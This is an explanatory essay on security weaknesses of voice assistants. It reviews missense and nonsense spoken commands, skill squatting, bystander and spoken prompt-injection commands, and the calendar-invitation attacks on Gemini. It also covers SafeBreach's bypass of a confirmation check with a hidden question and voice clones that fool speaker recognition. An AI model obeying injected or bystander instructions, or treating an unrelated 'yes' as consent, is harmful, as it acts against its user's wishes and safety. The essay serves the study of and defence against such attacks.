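The assistant's reply can also reveal the attack. An attacker only needs to disguise a command when somebody is in the room to hear it, and that person will also hear the reply, such as a bank balance nobody asked for. To steal that information, the attacker needs the spoken reply and a way to record it, such as a hacked device with a microphone in the same room. Disguised commands therefore make most sense for actions with a short or silent result, carried out while people are at home but not paying attention.

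Bispham pointed out that missense attacks are also deniable. If a sentence in a cookery video makes a smart speaker pay a bill, the natural explanation is that the device made a mistake, and the person who wrote the sentence can say so. Burger King could not have used that excuse, because its actor addressed the device by name.

The assistant's records would complicate the denial. Bispham found her test sentences transcribed as spoken in the voice history of Amazon's app. An investigator could trace an unwanted payment to an odd remark, and perhaps to the video it came from. A nonsense attack would leave a more misleading record. The transcript of "smots kai spaim" reads "what's my name", as if the owner had asked.

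### Slips of the tongue and skills with similar names

Two other groups studied the same tolerance in experiments where the user gives a genuine command but a malicious skill may answer it. The attacker doesn't have to play a sound in the victim's home, because the victim supplies the speech.

Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, began by measuring errors in speech recognition. They used recordings of 60 Americans saying 188 single words and sent each recording to Alexa 50 times. Alexa transcribed 69 per cent correctly. It would do better with whole sentences, which give the recogniser context, but a skill's name may also be only a word or two long.

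Alexa misheard 24 of the words more than half the time, usually as the same wrong word, such as "call" for "coal" or "lock" for "luck". A dishonest developer could publish a skill under the wrong word and receive requests meant for the right one, which Kumar and colleagues call skill squatting. They tested 27 pairs of names in a private developer environment to avoid affecting real customers. In 25 pairs, at least one request for the genuine skill opened the squatter's, and every request for "Coal" opened "Call". In the other two pairs, one of which was "Boil" and "Boyle", no request did.

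Some errors were specific to a group of speakers. Kumar and colleagues found names that would catch mainly people from one region of the United States or of one gender. In 8 of 11 regional tests and 10 of 12 gender tests, the squatted name caught significantly more of the intended group than of speakers in general.

In *Life after Speech Recognition* (2019), Zhang, Xu and colleagues argued that natural language understanding deserved more of the blame. They asked 40 people to use Alexa skills from memory, and Alexa failed to handle 119 of the 312 usable recordings as intended. In many of these, the speaker had made a slip, for instance asking for "Airport Security Line Waiting Time" when the skill's name ended in "Wait Times".

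To separate mishearing from misunderstanding, the researchers had people transcribe the 119 failures, then had a computer read the transcripts aloud clearly. The transcribers agreed on 109, and 84 of these still failed, so most of these failures arose in the step that matches words to skills and intents. This fits Bispham's finding that Alexa could transcribe a sentence perfectly and still choose the wrong action.

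Zhang and colleagues then built LipFuzzer, a program that predicts the slips people are likely to make when giving a command and tests how the assistant responds to them. It flagged 26,790 of 32,892 Alexa skills as potentially vulnerable, and 2,295 of 2,328 add-ons for Google Assistant. In samples of those flagged, the researchers confirmed about 71 per cent of the Alexa skills and 29 per cent of the Google add-ons as vulnerable. If the Alexa rate held for all the flagged skills, about 19,000 would be vulnerable, more than half of those examined.

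A slip counted as "vulnerable" if the assistant failed to do what the user wanted, even if it did nothing. To turn a slip into an attack, someone would have to publish a skill that responds to the mistaken name. In the researchers' example, a customer who wants "The True Bank Skill" says "The Truth Bank Skill" and gets someone else's skill, which might then ask for a password.

The stores did little to stop such a stranger. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, a later analysis of 90,194 skills, found that a developer could publish under any company's name and change the skill's code after Amazon had approved it. Kumar and colleagues identified 381 pairs of existing skills with confusable names, many of them innocent collections of facts, but found no clear evidence that anyone was squatting on purpose. One customer complained that Phish Geek, a skill about the rock band Phish, kept telling him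 about fish, probably because his requests were opening another skill called Fish Geek.

Bispham and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that their own kind of attack could use these errors. If a request for one skill can open another by mistake, an innocent phrase might open a genuine banking skill, and the attacker would not have to say its name aloud.

Tolerance of inexact names can also protect users against squatting. According to Zhang and colleagues, Google Assistant always accepted near misses, while Alexa required almost the exact name until the user had installed a skill. If a customer asks for "True Banks", a tolerant assistant opens "True Bank", while a stricter one leaves the mistaken name for somebody else to claim. This difference may partly explain why fewer of the flagged Google add-ons proved vulnerable.

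## Whether assistants built on language models can ignore irrelevant speech

Bispham and colleagues started from the premise that assistants can't process the whole of human language. Large language models have greatly weakened that premise since 2019, but the rest of the argument may still hold, because to ignore a remark, a listener has to both understand it and decide whether it calls for a response. A language model may understand a quarrel at the next table in a restaurant as well as a diner does, yet respond to it when the diner would keep eating.

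### What a language model makes of a missense sentence

Bispham's Alexa skill treated "Bill of an anchor" as a request to pay a bill. A language model is less likely to make that mistake because its layers repeatedly update each word's vector using the words around it, so "bill" gets a different vector next to "anchor" than next to "electricity". It also isn't limited to a few banking intents. Given the same phrase, it would probably explain what the bill of an anchor is. The assistant wouldn't pay a bill, but it would still have answered a phrase that wasn't meant for it.

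Repeating the missense experiments on Alexa+, Gemini for Home and Siri AI would test this prediction directly. Some indirect evidence comes from speech that includes the words of a command but isn't meant as one. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) tested six audio language models on 223 monologues, recorded by speakers for the study, in which people planned aloud, regretted something, quoted somebody or were sarcastic. To take an invented example, someone who mutters "oh great, book another flight, that'll help" doesn't want a flight. The correct output was always silence. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, staying silent 68.6 per cent of the time, while Step-Audio-R1.1 did so only 22.4 per cent of the time. The figures may understate how well the models understood the speech, because offering sympathy counted as a failure, just as carrying out the command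 did.

*Full-duplex* models, which listen while they speak, can look better on this kind of test than they are. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) reports that rhetorical questions had almost no effect on whether two such models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, started to speak. But false statements and mentions of danger also had little effect. The models reacted to direct address and to pauses, so their silence after a rhetorical question doesn't show that they recognised it as rhetorical.

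Better understanding also helps less when the speech recogniser has already got the words wrong. Google Assistant's recogniser transcribed the gibberish "smots kai spaim" as "what's my name", so a language model working only from the transcript would be given an ordinary question. An audio language model has a better chance of rejecting the gibberish because it processes the sound itself.

### Why a model answers when nobody asked

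Language models tend to answer because of how they are trained. Engineers show a model many requests, each paired with a good reply, and adjust it to make those replies more probable. If silence is never the right output in these examples, the model learns to give silence almost no probability.

Adding training examples that call for silence isn't enough by itself. Suppose they make up 20 per cent of the training data. A model that can't distinguish them from the other examples does best in training by giving silence a probability of 0.2 every time. If it then outputs whichever option is more probable, it always answers. It learns when to stay silent only if it finds something in the input that separates the two kinds of example.

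Tests have also encouraged models to respond to all speech. *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks for spoken language require a response to every item, so a model can't earn points on them by staying silent.

The habit suits a typed chat, where the user has addressed every message to the model. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, argue that it doesn't suit a microphone, because even a perfect speech recogniser can't tell whether a command was meant for the assistant. They set out three conditions for acting correctly: the speaker was addressing the assistant, the speaker had the authority to make the request, and the assistant got the words right. All three must hold, so

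P(right to act) ≤ the smallest of P(addressed), P(authorised) and P(words right)

If the three are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that acting is right is 0.95³, or about 0.86. That is too low for the payment in the earlier example, which required 0.95. The probability can be much lower when little of the speech is meant for the device. Kim's team assumed a home in which 8 of every 100 stretches of speech are for the device. Without evidence of whom people are addressing, an assistant that understood all 100 perfectly would still have only an 8 per cent chance of being right to act on any one of them.

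Zhang, Hu and Sun tested whether models use such evidence. They made 400 pairs of recordings with synthetic voices. In one recording of each pair, the user introduces a subject and then gives a command, such as sending a message or placing an order. In the other, a different, more distant voice gives the same command after a 0.6-second pause. The researchers wanted the model to obey the user and stay silent for the bystander.

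| Model | Chose the right function for the user | Stayed silent for the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-R1.1 | 96% | 1% |
| Nemotron-Omni | 84% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77% | 1% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 53% | 14% |

Kimi-Audio responded to bystanders least often, but it also mishandled nearly half of the user's own commands. The researchers' rule suits smart glasses with one owner better than a kitchen speaker that several family members may use. But a model that hardly ever distinguishes the user's voice from a bystander's can't protect an owner who wants that protection.

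More capable models won't necessarily be better at holding back. Latif and colleagues cite AgentAbstain, a test of 17 leading models on typed tasks, each paired with a slightly altered version that the model should refuse to carry out. The best model handled both versions correctly in only 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, the models did 21 percentage points better on tasks they should carry out than on those they should refuse, and skill at the tasks had little to do with skill at holding back.

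### Ways to make a model hold back

*A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) lists two main ways to filter out other people's speech: recognise the user's voice, or have the language model judge whether the speech is relevant. The model can act on that judgement only if silence is one of its possible outputs. BayLing-Duplex, for example, has one marker for staying silent and another for starting to speak. *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework* (2026) describes a system that chooses between a full reply, an interruption, a brief "uh-huh" and waiting. *Cocktail-Talker* (2026) distinguishes listening silently from ignoring, because a remark that needs no answer may still matter later.

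Zhang, Hu and Sun trained Qwen3-Omni on about four fifths of their own recordings and on other voice tasks, then tested it on the remaining recordings. Before this training, it never stayed silent when the bystander gave a command. Afterwards, it stayed silent for 73 of the bystander's 80 commands and chose the right function for all 80 of the user's.

Further tests, which changed one feature at a time, showed that the model had partly learned to reject distant speech. When the bystander was as close as the user, the model stayed silent only half the time. Its training examples had always combined a new voice with distance and a pause, so they did little to teach it to rely on the voice alone. Retraining with distance and pauses mixed more evenly raised the rate of silence to 82.5 per cent, but accuracy on a separate test of function calls fell from 90 to 83 per cent.

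The same training barely changed how the model responded to people talking to themselves. It stayed silent for 50 per cent of those recordings before the training and 52 per cent after. The researchers then used reinforcement learning. For each pair of recordings, they sampled several outputs, scored each right action +1 and each wrong one −1, and trained the model towards outputs that beat the pair's average. A model that obeys both voices scores +1 with the user and −1 with the bystander, so this training makes it more likely to obey the user and less likely to obey the bystander. After this stage, the model stayed silent for 60 per cent of the self-talk recordings, while the bystander result changed only from 73 to 74 out of 80. The test used only a few dozen recordings of self-talk and one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

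Latif and colleagues took another approach and built a program, separate from the language model, to make the decision. For each action the model proposes, the program chooses whether to carry it out, wait, ask a question or stay silent. It estimates whom the speaker was addressing and also considers the speaker's identity, the recogniser's confidence and how serious a mistake would be. They tested it on recordings from smart glasses with Qwen2-Audio, a fairly old model.

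| Method | Acted on speech meant for other people | Served genuine requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 41.2% | 88.4% |
| Model with the best written instructions | 19.4% | 84.7% |
| Separate decision program | 7.9% | 84.6% |

The program's last figure holds only if every question it asks gets a useful answer. If one in five doesn't, it serves 79 per cent. It also asks questions in about a quarter of genuine requests and more than a third of the conversations that had nothing to do with it, which a household might find as annoying as the mistakes the questions prevent. When the model used a transcript instead of the sound to judge whom the speaker was addressing, the program acted on 21.6 per cent of speech meant for others. Much of the benefit therefore came from the way people spoke.

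Some models learn to speak too rarely. *When2Speak* (2026) describes text models trained to join group conversations at the right moment. They spoke out of turn less than 1 per cent of the time but stayed silent on 74 to 79 per cent of the turns when they should have spoken. Reinforcement learning can reduce this problem. In *Cocktail-Talker*, it raised the model's response rate on such turns from about 80 to 87 per cent.

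A name makes it easier to tell whether a request is meant for the assistant, just as a wake word does. Ma and colleagues wrote 2,000 conversations among three or four people and an assistant called Aria. Each has two versions, one where the request names Aria and one where the context shows whom it is for. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given transcripts labelled with the speakers' names, answered 64.3 percentage points more often when the request named Aria. Eight speech models given the audio showed no significant difference. They apparently made little use of the name in deciding whether to speak, even though it was the clearest clue.

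### Silence in live conversation

Newer conversational models are better at ignoring background speech. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) includes a test that plays unrelated remarks in a second, quieter voice while the model is talking. On this benchmark, the model in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) responded to background speech less often than the older models Moshi and Freeze-Omni.

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 full-duplex models, partly on recordings of real conversations. In one part, the models heard background speech or remarks meant for somebody else while it was still the user's turn to speak. The median model stayed silent in 75.4 per cent of cases. When a model stayed silent, the researchers also checked whether its next reply ignored the irrelevant speech.

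| Model | Stayed silent | Kept ignored speech out of its later reply | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice | 98.5% | 75.4% | 74% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 93.5% | 73.8% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 79.0% | 81.3% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 68.5% | 79.9% | 55% |

The middle column covers only the cases in which the model stayed silent, and the last column is the product of the two rates. Grok Voice almost never spoke when it shouldn't have, but speech it had apparently ignored affected about a quarter of its later replies. An attacker might not need the assistant to respond at once if a remark can change what it tells the user a minute later.

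These rates of silence are far higher than those in Zhang, Hu and Sun's test, and differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. A bystander who says "send the message" gives the model something it can do, while most background chatter doesn't. In *DuplexAct*, the user also hadn't finished speaking, so a model could pass by waiting for the user to finish. The four models in the table were generally slow to speak, and started a reply within the required time in only 28 to 41 per cent of the cases that called for one.

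### When somebody else interrupts

An assistant may also need to ignore only part of what it hears. In *Still Between Us?*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one person is talking to an assistant and another cuts in. They used research on human conversation to define 26 kinds of interruption, including corrections, objections, reminders, anecdotes and unrelated questions. A language model wrote interruptions to fit existing requests, and speech software read the user's part and the interruption in different voices. This produced about 80,000 of their 88,000 training examples.

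The researchers' preferred strategy depends on whether the interruption helps with the request. If a user asks the assistant to add coffee to the shopping list and somebody else says to get decaf, the assistant should ask the user whether to add decaf. If the other person asks what's for dinner, the assistant should add the coffee and say nothing about dinner.

Their main test, TPI-Test, consists of 2,000 recordings, also made with synthetic voices. Five existing models followed the strategy in only 19 to 24 per cent of them. The models often treated two people as one. When a user asked who developed the Xbox and another voice said to ask about the PlayStation instead, Kimi-Audio answered "Sony". In another recording, a user had begun asking about a baseball team's nickname when somebody else offered to double-check it, and ChatGPT-4o-audio told the user to go ahead and double-check.

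The existing models had no instructions about the strategy, which partly explains their low scores. An automated judge still rated ChatGPT-4o-audio's answers 4.06 out of 5 for helpfulness on average. But instructions alone raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score only from 24 to 37 per cent, even though Lee and colleagues told it that several people were present and whether to consider or ignore the second speaker in that recording.

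A model could also pass TPI-Test by looking for phrases typical of interruptions, such as "No, make it sound more casual instead". But people also say such things when they change their own minds. The researchers therefore built the Janus-Test, a second set of 2,000 recordings in which one voice speaks both parts, so the words suggest an interruption but the sound shows only one speaker.

| Version of Qwen2.5-Omni | Followed the strategy with two speakers (TPI-Test) | Wrongly found an interruption with one speaker (Janus-Test) |
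|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24% | 12% |
| Trained on interruptions | 82% | 86% |
| Also trained on ordinary requests | 82% | 67% |
| Also trained on one-voice lookalikes | 83% | 16% |

The original model rarely reacted to an interruption in either test, so its low error rate on the Janus-Test doesn't show that it could tell voices apart. Training on interruptions taught it to recognize them from the wording. It began to use the sound only when the researchers added about 8,000 examples in which a single voice spoke words that could have come from two people.

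Lee and colleagues also collected 100 clips of real people from meetings, the sitcom *Friends* and their own recordings. Training raised the model's score on these from 17 to 60 per cent, so it still mishandled two in five real interruptions. Every recording in the study contains a genuine request, so none of these scores measures whether the model could recognise a conversation that had nothing to do with it.

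### Silence as a product feature

Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes a feature for developers called proactive audio, which lets a Gemini model decide not to respond if what it hears isn't relevant. The feature was optional in Gemini 2.5 Flash Live. Dong and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which didn't support the feature according to an April 2026 version of the guide, so their 79 per cent doesn't measure how well it works. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes proactive audio as built into the newer Gemini 3.8 Live.

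In Google Cloud's example, a developer tells Gemini to speak only when the conversation turns to Italian cooking. Gemini stays silent while two people talk about cooking and French food. When one of them mentions liking Italian food and asks, "do you know how to make a pizza?", Gemini offers a recipe. But the question follows the other person's remark and may well have been meant for that person. Here Gemini filters speech by topic, much as an out-of-scope detector would, without establishing whom the speaker is addressing.

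Google Cloud says that proactive audio stops Gemini from responding to outside chatter, but gives no error rates. Gemini continues to process the conversation while silent, and Google charges developers for the audio it takes in. Google's guides are for companies building their own voice products, so they are weak evidence of how Gemini for Home behaves.

### Instructions in a stranger's voice

Prompt injection is text or speech from a third party that a language model follows as if its user had said it. The model receives its user's request and any other material, such as a web page or a recording, in one input. It has no fully reliable way to separate instructions it should follow from words it should only treat as information. An injection can arrive in a message, and an audio language model may also follow one contained in sound.

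*Render Before Reading* (2026) compares the same injected instructions as text and as speech. Against GPT-Audio mini, they succeeded 27.3 per cent of the time as text and 1.3 per cent as speech. Against Qwen3.5 Omni plus, the rates were 50.5 and 15.8 per cent. The genuine instructions were typed, which could explain the lower rates for speech if the models had learned to give text more weight than sound. A smart speaker can't use that difference to tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's, because it receives both as sound.

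More capable models aren't necessarily better at resisting spoken injections. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), which studied injections played alongside other audio, found that Gemini 3 Pro and the audio version of GPT-4o were vulnerable to a wider range of them than some lighter models were. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) examines instructions that people can't detect in a recording but that make a model disregard its user's request.

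An assistant misinterprets the words in a missense attack, whereas in a prompt injection it interprets them correctly but treats a stranger's words as its user's.

| What the assistant hears | Its mistake | Whether better understanding of language helps |
|---|---|---|
| A missense sentence | What the words mean | Yes |
| Nonsense syllables | Which words somebody said | Little, if it works from a transcript |
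| A bystander's command | Whose words they are | Not by itself |
| A spoken prompt injection | Whose words they are | Not by itself |

The 2019 argument therefore needs a different starting point. A language model that understands a remark may still respond to it because its training rewarded replies and because it can't reliably tell who is speaking to whom. The training experiments show that engineers can weaken this tendency. The last steps of the argument still hold, since an attacker can exploit any assistant that assumes a shared purpose.

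Better understanding does stop a missense attacker from disguising a command as unrelated speech. If the assistant interprets words as people do, anyone in the room would also recognise a spoken command that it obeys. The attacker then has to wait until nobody is listening or hide the command in sound that people can't make out.

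## Approval given to a question the user never heard

An attacker can also rely on the user's own speech. When an assistant has just asked a question, a "yes" may be enough to make it act. The device's owner may mean the "yes" as a reply to the assistant, but it can still do the wrong thing if the question the owner heard differs from the one in the assistant's record.

"Yes" takes nearly all its meaning from the question before it. *Response particles beyond answering* summarises an analysis by the linguist Anders Holmberg, who treats the reply to "Did you feed the dog?" as a full sentence, "Yes, I fed the dog", of which only the first word is pronounced. The listener fills in the rest from the question. If the two sides have different questions in mind, they fill in different sentences. People usually discover such a mix-up through grounding, the checking that keeps their shared context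 in order, but an assistant may act on a "yes" without checking.

### Context that other people can write to

The developer of the 2019 banking skill fixed its context in advance, whereas Gemini builds much of its context from the user's data, some of which other people write. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* explains that Gemini can read out and answer messages in a phone's notifications, including those from social media apps, and that it summarises long messages unless the user asks for the full text. According to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*, Gemini can do this, and control most smart devices, while the phone is locked.

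Anyone who can make a notification appear on the phone can add words to what Gemini processes, as can anyone who can email the user, share a file with them or add an event to their calendar. A user can set Google Calendar to add all invitations, only those from known senders, or only those the user has responded to. Limiting invitations to known senders keeps out strangers, but not a colleague or a former partner.

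A listener also has trouble telling the sender's words from Gemini's summary and Gemini's own questions, because all three may come in the same synthetic voice when Gemini reads a message aloud.

### The calendar study

In February 2025, three researchers warned Google that a calendar invitation could make Gemini act against its user. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how they put instructions in the titles of invitations and sent them to their own accounts. Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, which brought the title into the conversation. In most of the attacks, the harmful action came one turn later, when the user said something as ordinary as "thanks".

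The researchers used this method to open a window, switch on a boiler and lights, delete an appointment, and start a Zoom call that showed the user on video. They also made the phone reveal its rough location by opening a web page, and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. For three of the study's 14 scenarios (phishing, false information in long-term memory, and an email that spreads itself), the paper relies on earlier work or on argument rather than a new demonstration.

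Nassi and colleagues rated 73 per cent of the threats as high to critical, although their list puts ten of the 14, or 71 per cent, in that range. The rating combines the possible damage with how easy the attack is, based on factors such as equipment, skill and preparation time. It doesn't measure how often the attacks happen. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes attacks of this kind as "exceedingly rare".

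Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its reply, though the researchers had filmed them working on its live products. It gave the problem high priority and added software that looks for malicious instructions in incoming text. It also handled links more strictly and asked users more often to confirm sensitive actions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives deleting a calendar event as an example of an action that may need confirmation. Google then reran the researchers' attacks, with many variations, to check that the defences worked.

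Requiring confirmation was a sensible response to the calendar attacks. A user who says "thanks" hasn't approved anything, so requiring the assistant to ask a question and hear "yes" should stop an attack that relies on politeness. However, this rule also gives attackers a reason to try to get a "yes" from the user.

### Fake Context Alignment

One of the three researchers, Or Yair, later tested the new defences. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), published by his employer, the security company SafeBreach, describes a way to bypass them using message notifications instead of invitations.

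Yair first tried the old method, and Gemini refused every time. But Gemini opened the window if it first asked "Do you want to open the window?" and the user said "yes". Yair concluded that a security check probably compared the user's last words with Gemini's last output, and allowed the action if the "yes" made sense as a reply.

Such a check establishes that the question was in Gemini's output, but not that the user heard and understood it. In Yair's attack, the output included a request for permission that the user either did not hear, because Gemini didn't read that part aloud, or could not understand. When the user said "yes" to a harmless question, the check counted the answer as approval of the hidden request. SafeBreach named the method Fake Context Alignment.

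This attack works better through a voice assistant than on a screen. Gemini opens the microphone whenever it asks a question, which invites a quick reply. People also tend to have their messages read aloud when they can't look at the phone. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* describes driving as the most worrying case.

With a false approval, Yair could again control windows, a boiler and lights, open web pages that located the phone or downloaded files to it, and start a Zoom video call. In this attack, but not in the calendar study, Gemini also saved an invented fact in its long-term memory (that the user's name was Danny) and scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. The memory belongs to the user's account, so the false fact would carry over to the user's other devices.

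Yair had suspected that Google protected these lasting changes with a stricter check. If it did, the same misplaced "yes" still passed that check.

Without needing the user's approval, an instruction in a notification could also make Gemini read out a fake message and attribute it to a real contact, such as the user's manager. A driver who hears that their manager wants documents uploaded to a certain folder has little reason to doubt it.

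SafeBreach published videos of the attacks but no success rates. It inferred its explanation of Google's check from the outside. For the Zoom demonstration, Yair had to change a setting on the test phone so that a trusted web address led somewhere else. SafeBreach also sells security products. According to The Hacker News (2026), the feature existed only on Android, and there is no evidence that anyone has used the method in a real attack.

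SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that it had mitigated the problem. The Hacker News gives the same dates, and SecurityWeek gives August and mid-November. The details became public in June 2026, more than six months after the fix.

### What Google's fix changed

In the 2025 study, Nassi and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of powerful processors and perhaps months of preparation to get past a full set of defences. Google described its new defences to the researchers on 26 June 2025, and less than two months later Yair, working by trial and error, reported a way round them. Google's defences differed from the set in the study, so this attack is not a strict test of the estimate, but the estimate was far too high for the defences Google had in place.

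Google's November fix was an improved content classifier, which checks incoming text for malicious instructions and stops a hostile message before it can affect the conversation. Nothing in SafeBreach's account suggests that Google changed the rule for matching a "yes" to a question, so a message the classifier missed might still exploit that rule.

Filters still miss some malicious messages. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that the security company Miggo had again used a calendar invitation to mislead Gemini, which copied summaries of private meetings into a new event that outsiders could sometimes see. The filters let the instructions through because they looked plausible on their own. Google fixed that flaw as well. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that prompt injection is not a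 problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

Gavish lists user confirmation among the "deterministic" defences, which follow fixed rules and don't depend on a model's judgement. A fixed rule can require Gemini to ask before it opens a window. But the meaning of the user's reply still depends on the conversation, and an attacker may have written part of it.

### The same mistake without an attacker

An assistant can wrongly assume that the user heard its question even when nobody intends harm. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to clear her calendar for Saturday. It finds three events, including her son's football match, and asks whether to delete them. Just then her son asks whether she is coming to the match, and she says "yes". The assistant treats her answer as approval and deletes all three events.

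Her "yes" was not meant for the assistant, so a good enough detector could have rejected it. But one syllable has little tone or wording to judge by. The detectors described earlier also treat a recent exchange with the assistant as a sign that the next remark is meant for it. This is usually right, but here it would make the error more likely.

Now suppose the son is out and a passing lorry drowns out most of the assistant's question. The woman hears only "... all right?", thinks the assistant is asking whether the list of events is correct, and says "yes". This time she is talking to the assistant, so even a perfect detector of addressed speech would let the word through. Fake Context Alignment has the same structure, except that an attacker causes the misunderstanding on purpose and chooses the action it concerns.

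The Echo in Portland that sent a family's conversation to an employee in 2018 had also asked for confirmation. According to Amazon's statement, quoted in *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation* (Pullen, 2018), Alexa asked by saying the contact's name followed by "right?" Even someone who heard the question and answered it would have confirmed a name without hearing what Alexa was about to send. According to Google's *Send and receive messages*, its assistant in cars repeats the message before asking whether to send it.

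| Situation | What the person was responding to | What the assistant counted as approved | Meant for the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, 2018 | Other people's talk | Sending a recording to a contact | No |
| The son's question | Whether she is coming to the match | Deleting Saturday's events | No |
| The passing lorry | Whether the list is correct | Deleting Saturday's events | Yes |
| Fake Context Alignment | A harmless question from Gemini | Opening a window, for example | Yes |

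Latif and colleagues give three conditions for acting correctly, which are that the speaker was addressing the assistant, had the authority to make the request, and said the words that the assistant recorded. The last two cases in the table meet all three, but acting is still wrong. Acting correctly on a reply therefore requires a fourth condition, that the user was answering the question in the assistant's record. If each condition independently has a 0.95 probability of being met, adding the fourth lowers the chance that acting is right from 0.86 to 0.81.

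### How much a bare "yes" proves

A "yes" is evidence of approval only to the extent that people who want the action are more likely to say it than people who don't. Bayes' rule, which the speech recogniser used to choose between words, gives the strength of that evidence:

P(wants it | "yes") = P("yes" | wants it) × P(wants it) / P("yes")

Suppose an assistant detects a possible request for a payment, puts the probability that the user wants it at 0.5, and asks the user to confirm. Among users who hear the question properly, 98 per cent of those who want the payment say "yes", and 2 per cent of those who don't want it say "yes" by mistake. A "yes" then raises the probability to 0.98, above the 0.95 that the payment in the earlier example required.

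If one user in ten is answering some other question, and always says "yes" to it, the probability rises only to 0.89, so the assistant should no longer pay. If every user is answering another question, as an attacker would arrange, the "yes" does not change the probability. In Yair's attack, the probability presumably started near zero, since the user had shown no interest in opening a window.

Writers on consent reach a similar conclusion. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes valid consent as permission for a specific action, which lifts a person's normal protections only in limited ways and in a particular context. On this view, a user who answers "yes" to "are you there?" has not given permission to do anything with the windows, however clearly they say it.

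*Contentment is not consent*, an article on the law about confining disabled people, discusses the philosopher Tom Dougherty's view that people consent validly only if they have understood the relevant information. In one of Dougherty's cases, a patient and a medic share no language. The patient can't give valid consent, however well they both mean, so the medic must justify the treatment by the patient's interests instead. A user who can't understand the assistant's question is in much the same position, except that the attacker can't justify the action by the user's interests.

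That standard was made for medical treatment and would be excessive for turning on a lamp, where nobody needs to weigh risks and alternatives. Knowing which action is being approved is a much lower requirement, but a user whose "yes" was meant for something else doesn't meet it.

The article also points out that a refusal counts even if the person could not have given valid consent, because someone who refuses is only declining to give up a protection. An assistant can reasonably make the same distinction and accept "no" more readily than "yes". If the woman had said "no" to her son, the assistant would have kept her Saturday events, and she could have asked again.

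## Safeguards that do not rely on the speaker's good faith

An assistant that can pay household bills may hear a voice from the television say "pay my bill" just after something has woken it. The voice may belong to a character in a drama, or an attacker may have hijacked the television to play a recording of a stranger's voice or a copy of the owner's. In all three cases the assistant would understand the words correctly, and they would pass any confidence threshold because they closely match the sample sentences for paying a bill. A safeguard has to check who is speaking or whether the owner wants the payment, or limit the damage from a mistake.

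### Recognising the speaker

Speaker recognition turns the voice in a request into a vector and compares it with vectors made from recordings of the people in the household. If it is similar enough to one of them, the assistant treats the speaker as that person. With this safeguard, the assistant assumes that speech is meant for it only when it recognises the voice.

The makers sell the feature mostly as a convenience. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists personal greetings, calendars and music, and mentions only one protective use, restricting orders to recognised members of the household. According to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, that restriction doesn't cover Amazon Pay transactions or digital purchases such as Kindle books. It therefore wouldn't apply to a skill that took bill payments through Amazon Pay.

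Google's Voice Match can link up to six people to a smart speaker. Google Assistant treats anyone else as a guest and withholds personal results, but Google warns that someone whose voice resembles the owner's might still be able to view the calendar or send an email. On Gemini for Home, guests can play music from the account of the first person who set up Voice Match, according to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*.

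Apple's HomePod also recognises up to six people. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*, guests can play music and set timers, but messages, calls and calendars are handled by a feature called Personal Requests, which requires voice recognition. For some of these requests, the owner must also authenticate on an iPhone.

None of these guides gives an error rate, and in early tests by outsiders, faked commands often fooled the assistants. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), synthetic copies of 14 people's voices fooled Alexa 62.2 per cent of the time on average. The fake commands opened private emails, checked calendars and requested financial transactions. *On-Device Voice Authentication with Paralinguistic Privacy* (2022) reports that at least one faked command for each of its 20 participants fooled the assistants it tested (Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri).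 Several of those commands, such as setting an alarm, would do little harm whoever gave them.

Voice cloning has since become cheaper and better. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested clones of 50 Mandarin speakers, made with three freely available programs from 20 minutes of each person's speech. With a speaker recogniser's threshold set to accept only one impostor in 10,000, the clones passed 43.1, 56.2 and 82.7 per cent of the time, depending on the program. The abstract refers to commercial systems, but the recogniser was a research model that the team had trained, so the rates may not apply to Alexa or Siri. The results don't include how often this threshold rejected the real speaker.

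Voice clones pass speaker recognition because it measures how similar two voices are, and clones are made to sound like a particular person. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) describes the same problem in forensic work, where examiners compare a disputed recording with a known one. Modern synthetic speech could receive scores that overlapped those of genuine recordings, and the examiners' procedure had no separate calibrated test for whether a voice was synthetic.

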